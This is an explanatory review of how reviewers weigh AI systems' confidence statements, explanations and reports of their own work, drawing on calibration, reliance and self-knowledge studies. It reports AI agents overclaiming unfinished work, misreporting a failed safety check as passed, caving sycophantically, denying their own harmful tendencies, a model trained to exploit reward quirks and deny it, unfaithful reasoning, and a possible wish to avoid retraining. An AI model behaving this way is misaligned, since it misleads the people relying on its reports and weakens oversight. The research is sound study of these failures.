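# How people use AI systems' unverifiable self-reports when one reviewer decides and when decisions are distributed

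## Reports that cannot be checked, and who decides on them

AI systems that answer questions or carry out tasks usually also produce self-reports, which are statements of how sure the system is, why it settled on an answer, or what it did to get there. People rely on these reports when they decide whether to accept the work, often with no practical way to check them. Computer scientists study how accurate the reports are, and psychologists study how readers interpret them. For decades, economists have studied the related problem of advice from someone who knows more than the person deciding. Much of the evidence on how the number of decision-makers affects the use of reports comes from economists' laboratory games. People played every part in those games, so the results may not hold when the adviser is an AI system.

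Suppose a purchasing officer at a hospital has to approve an AI system's answer that the hospital may leave a supply contract early. The system adds that it is 90% sure, that clause 14 overrides the notice period in clause 6, and that it read all forty attachments before answering. The officer has ten minutes, and reading the attachments would take her the whole afternoon. She is not a lawyer, so she could read clause 14 and still not know whether it overrides the notice period.

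The officer has three different self-reports in front of her. The 90% is a stated confidence, which a system can give as a percentage or in words such as "I'm not sure" (Steyvers and Peters's 2025 overview, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Researchers can also calculate a confidence from the probabilities that a language model assigns internally to the possible answers. This calculated confidence tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, but the officer never sees it.

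The remark about clause 14 is an explanation, which could be legally sound and still misdescribe what led the system to its answer. The claim about the forty attachments is a report of what the system did, and its truth depends only on that. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses "overclaiming" for a final response that reports work the system's own log shows it did not do. It distinguishes this from hallucination, where the false statement is about the world, and from explanations that leave out what drove the answer. In the paper's file-review tasks, 67.9% of runs left at least one file unread, and 80.4% of those runs hid or denied the gap. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, misreported actions made up 10.3% of the failures, which is a share of complaints rather than a rate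 per task. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting the update.

### What makes a report unverifiable

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define verification as determining whether a proposed answer is correct. In their main example, an AI system reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If the system provides nothing else, a person must solve the maze herself, trust the system blindly or ignore it. If it also highlights the route, she can check it in a few seconds, although the maze may still have another route if the highlighted one runs into a wall. Most of the tasks in the studies they surveyed offer no comparable way to check the answer. For example, a system that predicts a defendant will reoffend may list the factors behind its prediction, but the reader still cannot tell from that list whether he will.

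Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a spectrum, and where a report falls on it depends on the person and the task as well as the explanation. A contract lawyer could test the remark about clause 14 in a minute. Smyth and colleagues could check every claim about file-reading because they had recorded every action the systems took, but a user who reads only the final message does not see such a record. Time matters too, and one software practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that manual review of AI-written code takes "three to four times as long" as generating it. Others in the study also described review as the part under pressure.

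So a report is unverifiable here if the reviewer cannot, with reasonable effort and expense, check it before she decides. Some such reports can be checked later. If the supplier sues, the officer will find out whether the system was right about clause 14, and a series of such discoveries would give her a track record for the system. But she will probably never learn whether clause 14 was the reason for the system's answer. No single outcome can refute a stated confidence of 90%, because one in ten answers at that level should be wrong. She would need a batch of answers to tell whether the system's stated confidence is reliable.

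### Calibration and discrimination

Take 100 answers that a system gave at 90%, and suppose that 70 of them turn out to be right. The system is overconfident by 20 points. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that level. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the usual measure, expected calibration error, as the average over all answers of

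|P(correct given confidence c) − c|,

which researchers estimate by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and comparing average confidence with average correctness in each bin. The 100 answers above all fall into one bin, with an error of 0.20.

Suppose another system states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration error is zero. Its user knows that about 30 of the next 100 answers will be wrong but can't tell which. This system lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones (psychologists call it "metacognitive sensitivity"). A common measure is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A perfect system scores 1, and the system that always states 70% scores 0.5, the same as assigning confidence at random.

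A system can also be poorly calibrated but discriminate well between its correct and incorrect answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a participant who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. Anyone who knew the pattern could avoid every error by discarding the responses rated 99%. Miscalibration can therefore often be corrected without changing the model, but if a system reports the same confidence for every answer, no adjustment to those reports can separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points to Platt scaling, a statistical correction that maps stated confidence onto observed accuracy, and adds that better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training.

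Real signals can differ in this way. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.036 for verbal confidence and 0.043 for a signal built on behavioural consensus, which are too close to give someone a reason to prefer either signal on calibration alone. Yet the consensus signal had more than double the resolution, meaning that the accuracy of the answers varied much more with its value. The ratio is approximate because the pooled comparison used somewhat different questions for each signal.

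Servajean and Servajean call a confidence score with zero sensitivity "entirely uninformative", which seems slightly too strong. The constant 70% is useless for sorting answers, but it shows how often the system is right overall, and the officer needs that figure once she has an opinion of her own.

### How much weight a report deserves

Suppose she does have one. She is right on 60% of questions like this, and after reading the contract she leans towards "no". The system is right 80% of the time and answers "yes". Assume that yes and no were equally likely before anyone looked, that each party's accuracy is the same whether the correct answer is yes or no, and that their errors are independent. The system's answer counts 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, in favour of yes, and her reading counts 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, in favour of no. Together they give odds of 4 to 1.5 for yes, a probability of about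 73%.

If the system is really right only 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1.5 and the probability is 50%. The screen shows the same "yes", "90% sure" and clause 14 in both cases, so she cannot tell whether she should give the report a good deal of weight or only as much as her own hunch.

Underuse means giving a report less weight than its reliability warrants. If the system is right 80% of the time and she still puts the probability of yes at 55%, she is underusing it. Misuse means giving a report too much weight, for instance by taking the 90% at face value, or applying it to the wrong part of a decision, as she would if she read "90% sure that the contract allows early exit" as "90% sure that leaving is a good idea". The terms go back to Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which discussed the misuse and disuse of automation and used "misuse" to mean over-reliance.

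A reviewer can weigh a report properly and still decide not to follow it. If wrongly leaving the contract would cost the hospital four times as much as wrongly staying in it, the officer should approve leaving only if the odds in favor are better than 4 to 1. At 4 to 1.5 she should refuse, and she would not be underusing the report.

Many experiments score people more crudely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives the common definitions: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, an officer for whom both errors are equally bad, and who follows the system every time the odds are 4 to 1.5 in its favor, over-relies in 27% of those cases, although no other policy would do better with the information she has. Guo, Wu and colleagues object to this scoring in *A Decision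 Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) and propose a different measure. They look only at cases where the person and the system disagree, and compare how often the person goes with the system to how often an ideal decision-maker would, given the same information and updating by Bayes' rule. They also divide the loss from falling short of this ideal into two parts. One part comes from siding with the system too often or too rarely. The other comes from siding with it about as often as one should but in the wrong cases, and telling people to trust the system more or less will not reduce that part.

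The calculation above depends heavily on the officer and the system making independent errors. If both rely on the same misleading summary page, they will tend to be wrong together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who overlooks this and treats agreement as independent corroboration, an error known as correlation neglect. If the officer is right 60% of the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong together 8% of the time and an answer they agree on is right 86% of the time. If they are wrong together 15% of the time instead, with each party's accuracy unchanged, an answer they agree on is right only 79% of the time. The system is also right in more of their disagreements, 83% instead of 73%, because the officer now shares most of its errors and can catch few of them.

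Professionals can also misjudge how to use an AI system's predictions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities. The system was more accurate than 78% of them, as judged against a panel of senior specialists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. In the model that best fits the data, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same image. In the paper's analysis, giving the predictions too little weight reduces their benefit but never leaves a person worse off than having no predictions, while treating them as independent can.

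All of this assumes that somebody knows how reliable the system is. The experimenter usually does, but the participant may not. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that there is then no single correct Bayesian answer, because it depends on what the participant assumes about the source. Their 377 participants judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their judgment. Roughly half received no information about the system's accuracy. In both groups, people revised their judgments most when the recommendation contradicted a firmly held view, and barely at all when it confirmed one. So when a study reports underuse, it normally means that participants would have done better, given the system's record, by giving its advice more weight. They did not necessarily reason badly, because they may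 never have seen that record.

### One decision-maker or several

So far there has been one system and one officer. Suppose instead that the hospital belongs to a group of two, each with its own contract with the same supplier and its own AI system that has read it. In a centralised arrangement both systems report to head office, which decides for both hospitals. In a distributed arrangement the two officers exchange their systems' reports and each then decides for her own hospital. (Economists call this decentralised.)

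The group wants each decision to suit the contract it concerns, which economists call adaptation. It also wants the two decisions to fit each other, which they call coordination, because it loses its volume discount if one hospital leaves and the other stays. These goals can conflict. Head office has read neither contract, so when it decides, it relies entirely on the reports it receives. An officer who decides for herself already has her own hospital's facts and needs the other report mainly to predict what her colleague will do. A bad report can do harm under either arrangement, by misleading head office about a contract or an officer about her colleague's decision.

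An AI system can both receive reports and make them. In some of the runs that Smyth and colleagues studied, a main agent handed parts of the review to subagents and wrote up what they reported. Requiring the agents to work this way increased the share of files they covered, but most of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's documentation for its model Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

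### Not knowing, and gaining by it

Suppose the system reports that the contract allows early exit when it does not. The system may have misread clause 14. Or its training may have rewarded answers that officers approved, and because officers like to hear yes, it produces yes even when it has evidence for no. The officer sees the same sentence in both cases.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) build a test on this difference in *The MASK Benchmark*. A model is inaccurate when its belief is false. It lies when it states something that differs from its belief and intends the receiver to accept it. A model can therefore be accurate and dishonest, or honest and wrong. They identify the belief by asking about a fact several times in neutral terms and requiring consistent answers, then check for lying by asking again in a setting that pressures the model to misstate the fact. "Belief" here means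 only the consistent answer a model gives without pressure, since it is disputed whether language models believe anything in the human sense. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives an example closer to the officer's position, in which an agent judges that a safety check failed but reports that it passed. An agent that wrongly judged that the check had passed, and reported so, would be honest but just as dangerous to rely on.

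The line is harder to draw for machines than for people. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows exactly what an adviser earns by exaggerating. An AI system has no such payoff. Its "gain" is whatever training has reinforced or whatever goal it has picked up, and it can acquire a habit of overstating how much work it has finished without anything we would call a plan. Smyth and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only whether the reported work took place and inferring nothing about intent.

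Still, the cause of the errors matters to anyone relying on a track record. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 reports. If its 20 errors come from ignorance and fall more or less anywhere, 80% is a fair guess for the next report. If all 20 fall among the 40 cases where a yes benefits the system, it is right only half the time in those cases, and its yes is no evidence there. The officer who leans "no" should then stay at 40% for yes, although the overall record would have taken her to 73%.

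The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists this as an open problem. Its agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) includes the question of how models will choose what information to reveal as they become more strategic. It suggests starting from the economics of cheap talk (messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked), of disclosure that the receiver can verify, of persuasion and of delegation. It also points out that the AI case differs from most of that literature because developers can respond to a system's reports by training it further to change what it wants, and a system that is aware of this may want to avoid the change.

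## How accurate AI systems are about themselves

To test a self-report, researchers need evidence that the purchasing officer lacks. They need the right answers to check a stated confidence, and a record of what the system did to check an account of its conduct. To check a claim about its inner workings, they need to have looked inside the system or, better, changed something there themselves. The tests below examine self-reports by AI systems, and people appear only as a comparison or as a source of ratings.

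### Stated confidence

The simplest way to obtain a confidence is to ask for one. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for an answer plus a probability from 0 to 100. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or a mental picture of moving objects. Others were close to hopeless, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. They marked the replies with the Brier score, the average of

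(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and says 25% every time scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored about the same (0.105). Five of the fifteen models did worse than the blind guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

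ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards discrimination. The perfectly calibrated system that always states 70% scores 0.21, which is worse than the guesser. So a score above 0.1875 doesn't show by itself that a model's confidence is off. For Flash-Lite there is other evidence: nearly all its stated probabilities sat either near 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident about spatial puzzles and about recalling words from books. Claude Opus 4.6 erred in the other direction and was underconfident on all four types of question.

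*ConfidenceBench* does not cover the models that companies have released since. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for almost all its answers. On the "clean" questions, the 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. On the "buried" questions, the figures were 98.4% and 81.4%. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated on the clean questions and mildly overconfident on the buried ones.

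The bunching is probably a bigger problem for a reviewer than the gap of about 16 points. The officer could learn to read 98% as 82%, but she still wouldn't know which answers to check.

A close relative of that model showed almost the opposite fault in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to put a probability on each. Several instances of the model then worked on them in parallel until 1 September. After the researchers removed problems that had already been solved or had faulty statements, 87 remained. The average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but the model solved nine, or 10.3%. Stating 50% every time would have given a better Brier score (0.25 instead of 0.351).

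Still, the order of the model's forecasts was informative, with a discrimination of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Four of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more were solved, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the ranking to decide which problems to try first, but should not rely on the percentages. The high forecasts tended to fail where the model had found a plausible way to reduce a conjecture to a simpler problem but the simpler problem remained unsolved, as happened with the only conjecture it rated at 90%.

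There were only nine successes, and several share a method, so the 0.71 rests on less evidence than it seems to. The model also picked the problems, so its behaviour below 50% is unknown. It made these forecasts before any serious attempt at the problems. Confidence in a finished answer may well behave differently, which could partly explain why the overconfidence here is so much larger than in the question-answering audit.

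### Likelihood in words

Few users ask AI systems to state their confidence as a percentage. They normally get wording such as "probably" or "I'm not certain, but". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate how confident hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to give any hedged sentence such a rating. This let them score wording and percentages on the same scale.

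On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the confidence expressed in GPT-5 mini's ordinary wording barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.54. Instructing the model to hedge when unsure raised the score to 0.60, and asking for a numerical confidence rating raised it to 0.74. But the numbers were less well calibrated, with an error of 0.32 against 0.21 for the hedged wording. On SimpleQA, a harder set on which the model gets only about a fifth of the questions right, the instruction to hedge raised the discrimination score of its wording to 0.81, the same as for numbers, but the numbers were better calibrated. It's hard to draw a general rule from these results, except that unprompted wording was a poor guide and a simple instruction improved it.

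These scores assume that the reader gives a phrase its ordinary probability. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, asked whether that probability suits a language model. They used earlier psychology studies to compile the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases. They then fitted a second set to a model's answers, choosing for each phrase the probability that best predicted whether answers containing it were right. If each answer contains only one phrase, the best-fitting probability is the share of answers with that phrase that were right, apart from some smoothing between similar phrases.

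| Phrase | People's value | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

On these science questions, answers that began with "I think" were correct more often than answers described as "very likely". But the right-hand column only records how GPT-4o's answers turned out, and nobody asked the model how it interprets the words. Some of the values also seem unreliable. The value for "likely" is exactly zero, and those for "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" are all exactly 0.355, which suggests that they are based on only a few answers. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

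I would put more weight on a broader comparison in the same paper. When Duan and colleagues used the human table to convert GPT-4o's phrases to values on school mathematics problems, discrimination was 0.41, worse than chance. Values fitted to the model raised it to around 0.6. Values fitted to one model also worked tolerably well for others, so models seem to share some patterns of phrasing that people do not.

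AI systems also have no single human standard to match when they express uncertainty in words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if both conditions are equally common. Ulmer and colleagues analysed five commercial models themselves and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The strength of the models' wording tracked correctness perfectly in some cases and was inversely related to it in others.

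### What models predict about their own conduct

Smyth and colleagues checked reports of finished work. A reviewer may also want to know how a system would behave in situations she has not yet seen, such as whether it would tell her if it ran out of time. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can answer such questions.

They used nine evaluations of behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and gaming a test to measure how often each of 12 model set-ups showed the behaviour under different conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They then asked the models to predict their own rates and correlated the predictions with the measurements. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line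 with the behaviour, and a model that predicts the same rate for every condition gets 0.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Asked about its own rate, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Asked about capable AI agents in general, same description | +0.16 |
| Asked to choose between two situations (paired comparison) | +0.22 |
| Asked about its own rate, shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
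| Asked about capable AI agents in general, same items | +0.28 |
| Not asked at all: average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

One reason a model predicts itself better when the question is about somebody else is that it often flatly denies the behavior when asked directly. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, put its own rate of caving in at 0% for every subject, which doesn't help identify where the problem is worse. On PropensityBench, a test of harmful tendencies, questions about any named model got the same denial in every situation, while questions about AI agents in general got answers that varied with the situation. Paired comparison also avoids this problem, because the model can choose the riskier of two situations without admitting to any particular rate.

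The other reason is that asking a general question loses very little accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar compared the answers each model gave with the test items in view against its own behaviour and that of other models. The answers fitted both about equally well (+0.27 for the answering model and +0.25 for other models). The average of other models' predictions about themselves fitted a given model's behaviour better than its own predictions did (+0.35 against +0.24). This looks like knowledge of how AI assistants tend to behave, picked up from text about them. If a model has only that knowledge to draw on, taking "you" out of the question removes the denial without removing the knowledge. Once the model has seen the exact test items, the general question has no clear advantage, since the difference between +0.28 and +0.24 is within the margin of error.

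One might object that the models all behave alike, so that there is nothing individual for them to know. That is nearly true of the capability test, where models largely agree on which subjects are hard and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation is specific to a model. On some of the agentic tests the figure is about 97%, and self-prediction was still weak there. (For long tasks the models saw only the opening situation, which makes any forecast difficult.)

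Naming the model did change the level of its predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, predictions about "you" were 15 percentage points lower than predictions about AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when the models could see the test items. On the capability test, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the prediction. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it deserves slightly less weight than the rest. However, they had preregistered the hypothesis that models would understate harmful behaviour, and the models did so by 42 points on PropensityBench.

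The study found no detectable advantage for frontier models. Their self-reports were 0.02 better than those of smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest gain is possible. The study also can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, though the difference may matter little to the officer. To learn how often the system skips attachments, she would do better to ask how often AI systems in general skip them, and better still to find out how often similar systems have been caught doing it.

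### Confessions

A developer can also try to train a model to be candid. Ordinarily, a model that admits to a shortcut during training risks a lower grade for its answer. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained models to give an answer and then write a confession. They rewarded the confession only for its honesty, so admitting a shortcut did not reduce the model's reward. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) report in *Split Personality Training* that this confession method missed few cases of misbehaviour.

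A reviewer needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a low miss rate, since a model that confessed after every answer would miss nothing. Rewarding honesty also does not prevent honest mistakes, such as when an agent wrongly registers a file as read. Dietz and colleagues add that the same weights produce the confession and the answer, so training for one could in theory make the other worse.

One method trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer. The researchers tested it on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward system and to deny doing so. One quirk favours answers that mention the populations of countries in brackets. When asked about its answers without the adapter, the model never admitted exploiting the quirks. With the adapter, it flagged 96.6% of the affected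 responses and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reviewing the same responses flagged 46.1% of the affected ones.

Dietz and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws on knowledge an outside reader lacks. Some of the gap might come from the training in reviewing, which the ordinary Llama did not receive. But several reviews described the invented quirks, which is hard to explain without some inside knowledge, because the adapter's training examples contained none of them. The figures are for the best of a few wordings of the question, and the researchers trained each version once.

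Half of the responses in the test were affected, but the share would presumably be much smaller in normal use. If it were 20 in 1,000, the adapter would catch about 19 of the affected responses and also flag 46 of the 980 clean ones, so roughly seven in ten flags would be false alarms. The flags might still be useful for deciding which responses to look at, but they would be a poor basis for rejecting work.

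### Access to internal states

Neither the forecasts nor the confessions show whether a model can report on its own computation. Ferrara (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* by altering some of the numbers that pass between layers in eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters, then asking each model whether anything had changed. Ferrara also asked the same question in matched sham runs, where nothing had been altered, so a model that always answered yes would do no better than one that always answered no.

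The models' answers gave no usable information about whether a run had been altered. Over 11,216 matched pairs from two of the models, discrimination was 0.5007, which is about chance. Qwen2.5-7B's answer was almost always that nothing had changed, while Mistral-7B's answers reported a change in 95% of the altered runs and 90% of the sham runs. None of the other six models, which Ferrara tested on far fewer pairs, distinguished altered runs from sham runs either.

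The models' internal states contained the information needed to report an alteration, so the weak point lies somewhere between those states and the models' reports. A simple classifier applied directly to the internal numbers identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral, and made no errors on 48 test cases when applied to later layers. A copy of Qwen that Ferrara had fine-tuned to report this kind of alteration got all 200 of its test cases right.

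Qwen's stated confidence carried a little information about whether something had changed, though a user who read only its yes or no would have learned nothing. Its average confidence in its "no" was 0.86 when nothing had changed and 0.62 when something had, with a discrimination of 0.647. A second model, GLM-4-9B, scored 0.587 on a similar measure. These were the two highest results among eight models, and with that many, one would expect an above-average score or two by luck. Ferrara treats the result for Qwen as established and the one for GLM as only suggestive.

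Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reach a more hopeful result with a different method. They trained a model, Qwen3-32B, to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. For example, Gregor Samsa chooses between washing machines, and hidden weights determine how much he cares about price, noise and three other features. The training examples showed which option to pick but not the weights. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to state the weights and compared its answer with the weights they had inferred from its choices.

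At an early stopping point in training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its statements about those choices correlated at only 0.25 with the choices themselves. Later in training, the correlation for choices had risen to 0.92 and the correlation for statements to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Someone who saw only the choices would have had trouble telling the earlier version from the later one.

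Atkinson and colleagues think some models report their preferences more accurately because of where they store what they have learned. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and it can presumably put a preference into words only if the preference is available before the last few. When the researchers removed the trained weights layer by layer, they found the preferences five or six layers earlier in the version that reported accurately. They also took a 14-billion-parameter model that failed at self-report after normal training and restricted the training to its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. Its reports became much more accurate. Finally, they estimated which parts of the trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting, and found more overlap in accurate reporters (0.34 against 0.08, over 32 pairs of models). A report can be accurate by luck or common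 sense, but the overlap is evidence that the report draws on the same stored preferences as the choice.

The two studies are compatible. Ferrara asked about a momentary disturbance that the models had never had reason to describe, while Atkinson and colleagues asked about preferences that long training had built into the weights. In both studies, a model can hold information that it doesn't report, and training can enable it to report that information. Ferrara's fine-tuned copy was trained directly to do this, while Qwen3-32B gained the ability as a by-product of its training. Size may also matter, since Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters and only the 32-billion-parameter model in the Qwen3 family came to report accurately under normal training.

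It is unclear whether the hopeful result extends to tendencies such as skipping files or agreeing with the user, because it was about the preferences of invented characters, which came down to five numbers. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training. The improvement also did not carry over broadly to other behaviours.

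### The reasons a model gives

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Dietz and colleagues, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time. Training that rewarded correct outcomes did not raise the figure above 28%.

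Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, so the 25% figure is not an estimate for today's models. But the problem has turned up repeatedly. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models produce plausible reasoning that omits the features that biased their answers. The same year, Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' stated reasoning could be less faithful than that of smaller models, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

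The written reasoning can also contain more than the answer does. Ferrara cites work on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in which the reasoning included politically sensitive material that the final output systematically left out. A reviewer who can see the reasoning may catch things that the answer hides, and these are worth taking seriously. She can conclude much less from what she doesn't find. Suppose that a misleading summary page has swayed half of a system's answers, and that the reasoning reveals this in a quarter of those cases and never mentions the page otherwise. If the reviewer finds no mention of the page, the chance that it swayed the answer falls only from 50% to 43%.

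## People shown an AI system's stated confidence

People who see an AI system's stated confidence tend to act on it, even when they have no evidence that it is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects decisions. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI system whose answers and stated confidence they had scripted.

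Participants first chose one of five answers on their own. They then saw the system's answer, with a line describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own answer. The system was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People working alone in a pilot study got about 26% right.

Fregosi and colleagues call the advice calibrated on eight of the puzzles, where the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven "miscalibrated" puzzles the labels were reversed, and on the other five they showed moderate confidence. The difference between the first two sets is closer to discrimination than to calibration, because the labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly in the first set and exactly backwards in the second. Reversed labels are a much worse fault than stating 98% confidence and being right 83% of the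 time.

Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. The backwards labels did no harm on balance because wrong advice lowers accuracy only when it replaces a right answer, and most participants probably didn't have one. Wrong advice would have lowered accuracy more among people who were good at the puzzles.

Nobody told the participants that some labels were reliable and others were not. Fregosi and colleagues suspect that they sensed it anyway, because they rated the advice as slightly more useful on the calibrated puzzles (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). This is weak evidence. The difference in ratings between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was five times as large, so a few extra high-confidence labels in one set of puzzles could produce the gap. Participants may also have recognised some right answers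 once they saw them, without sensing how reliable the labels were.

Their choices suggest that they simply followed the labels. One of the paper's measures compares how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. It was 0.46 when the advice was labeled high-confidence and 0.14 when it was labeled low-confidence. The figures for miscalibrated and calibrated puzzles are the same, because wrong advice counted as miscalibrated if its stated confidence was high and calibrated if it was low.

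The opposite mistake shows the same pattern. When people started out wrong and the system was right, they usually took its answer if it was highly confident and usually stayed wrong if it was only slightly confident. So both the 20-point gain and the 2-point gain come from one habit, which is to trust a confident system and ignore a hesitant one. The habit paid off on one set of puzzles and not on the other. (Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles themselves could account for some of the gap.)

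### Confidence in oneself

The purchasing officer weighed the system's answer against her own reading, which was right 60% of the time. To do this, she needs a fair idea of how accurate her own reading is, and working with a confident system may distort that idea. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 270 people who looked at short profiles and predicted whether the person in each one earned more than $50,000 a year.

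Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 alongside an AI system, then 40 more alone, and stated their confidence in each, from 51% to 100%. The system, a real machine-learning model, was right on 32 of the 40 profiles in the middle block, and its average confidence was 80.4%. The participants' own predictions were right about 64% of the time.

The researchers combined three roles for the system with two kinds of feedback, making six groups of 45 participants. In the first role, the system advised and the person made the final decision. In the second, the more confident prediction became the final decision. In the third, the system decided and the person only watched. For each role, half the participants learned after every prediction whether it was right. All participants gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the system's, so any change in their self-confidence had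 to come from what they had seen on earlier profiles.

Participants' average confidence moved closer to the system's 80.4% in the middle block. In the last block, without the system, it moved only part of the way back. The table shows how much the gap shrank, in standard deviations.

| | Alongside the system | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
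| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (could be chance) |

The system's role made no detectable difference, so it may be enough to watch a confident system at work.

Participants became no more accurate over the three blocks, so moving towards 80% made most participants' self-confidence less realistic. In the middle block, 201 of the 270 were overconfident, but their confidence was still below the system's. Before participants encountered the system, the more confident ones were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). In the later blocks, confidence and accuracy had no reliable relationship.

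It's less clear that people were copying the system's stated confidence. All six groups saw a system that was about 80% confident, and no group saw its predictions without the confidence. Some participants might have grown more confident with practice anyway. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who began above 80% became less confident, which practice would not explain, though people with extreme scores often score closer to the middle when measured again. A comparison group shown a less confident system would have settled the question.

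The effect on decisions is even less certain. When the system advised, participants whose self-confidence was poorly calibrated had somewhat lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.22) and rejected more of the right advice. When the more confident party prevailed, the correlation between calibration error and final accuracy was −0.43. Under that rule, a person who is right 64% of the time but claims 85% confidence overrules a system that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence. However, these correlations don't show that the system's confidence made decisions worse, because people who are bad at the task tend to have both a large calibration error and a poor final score.

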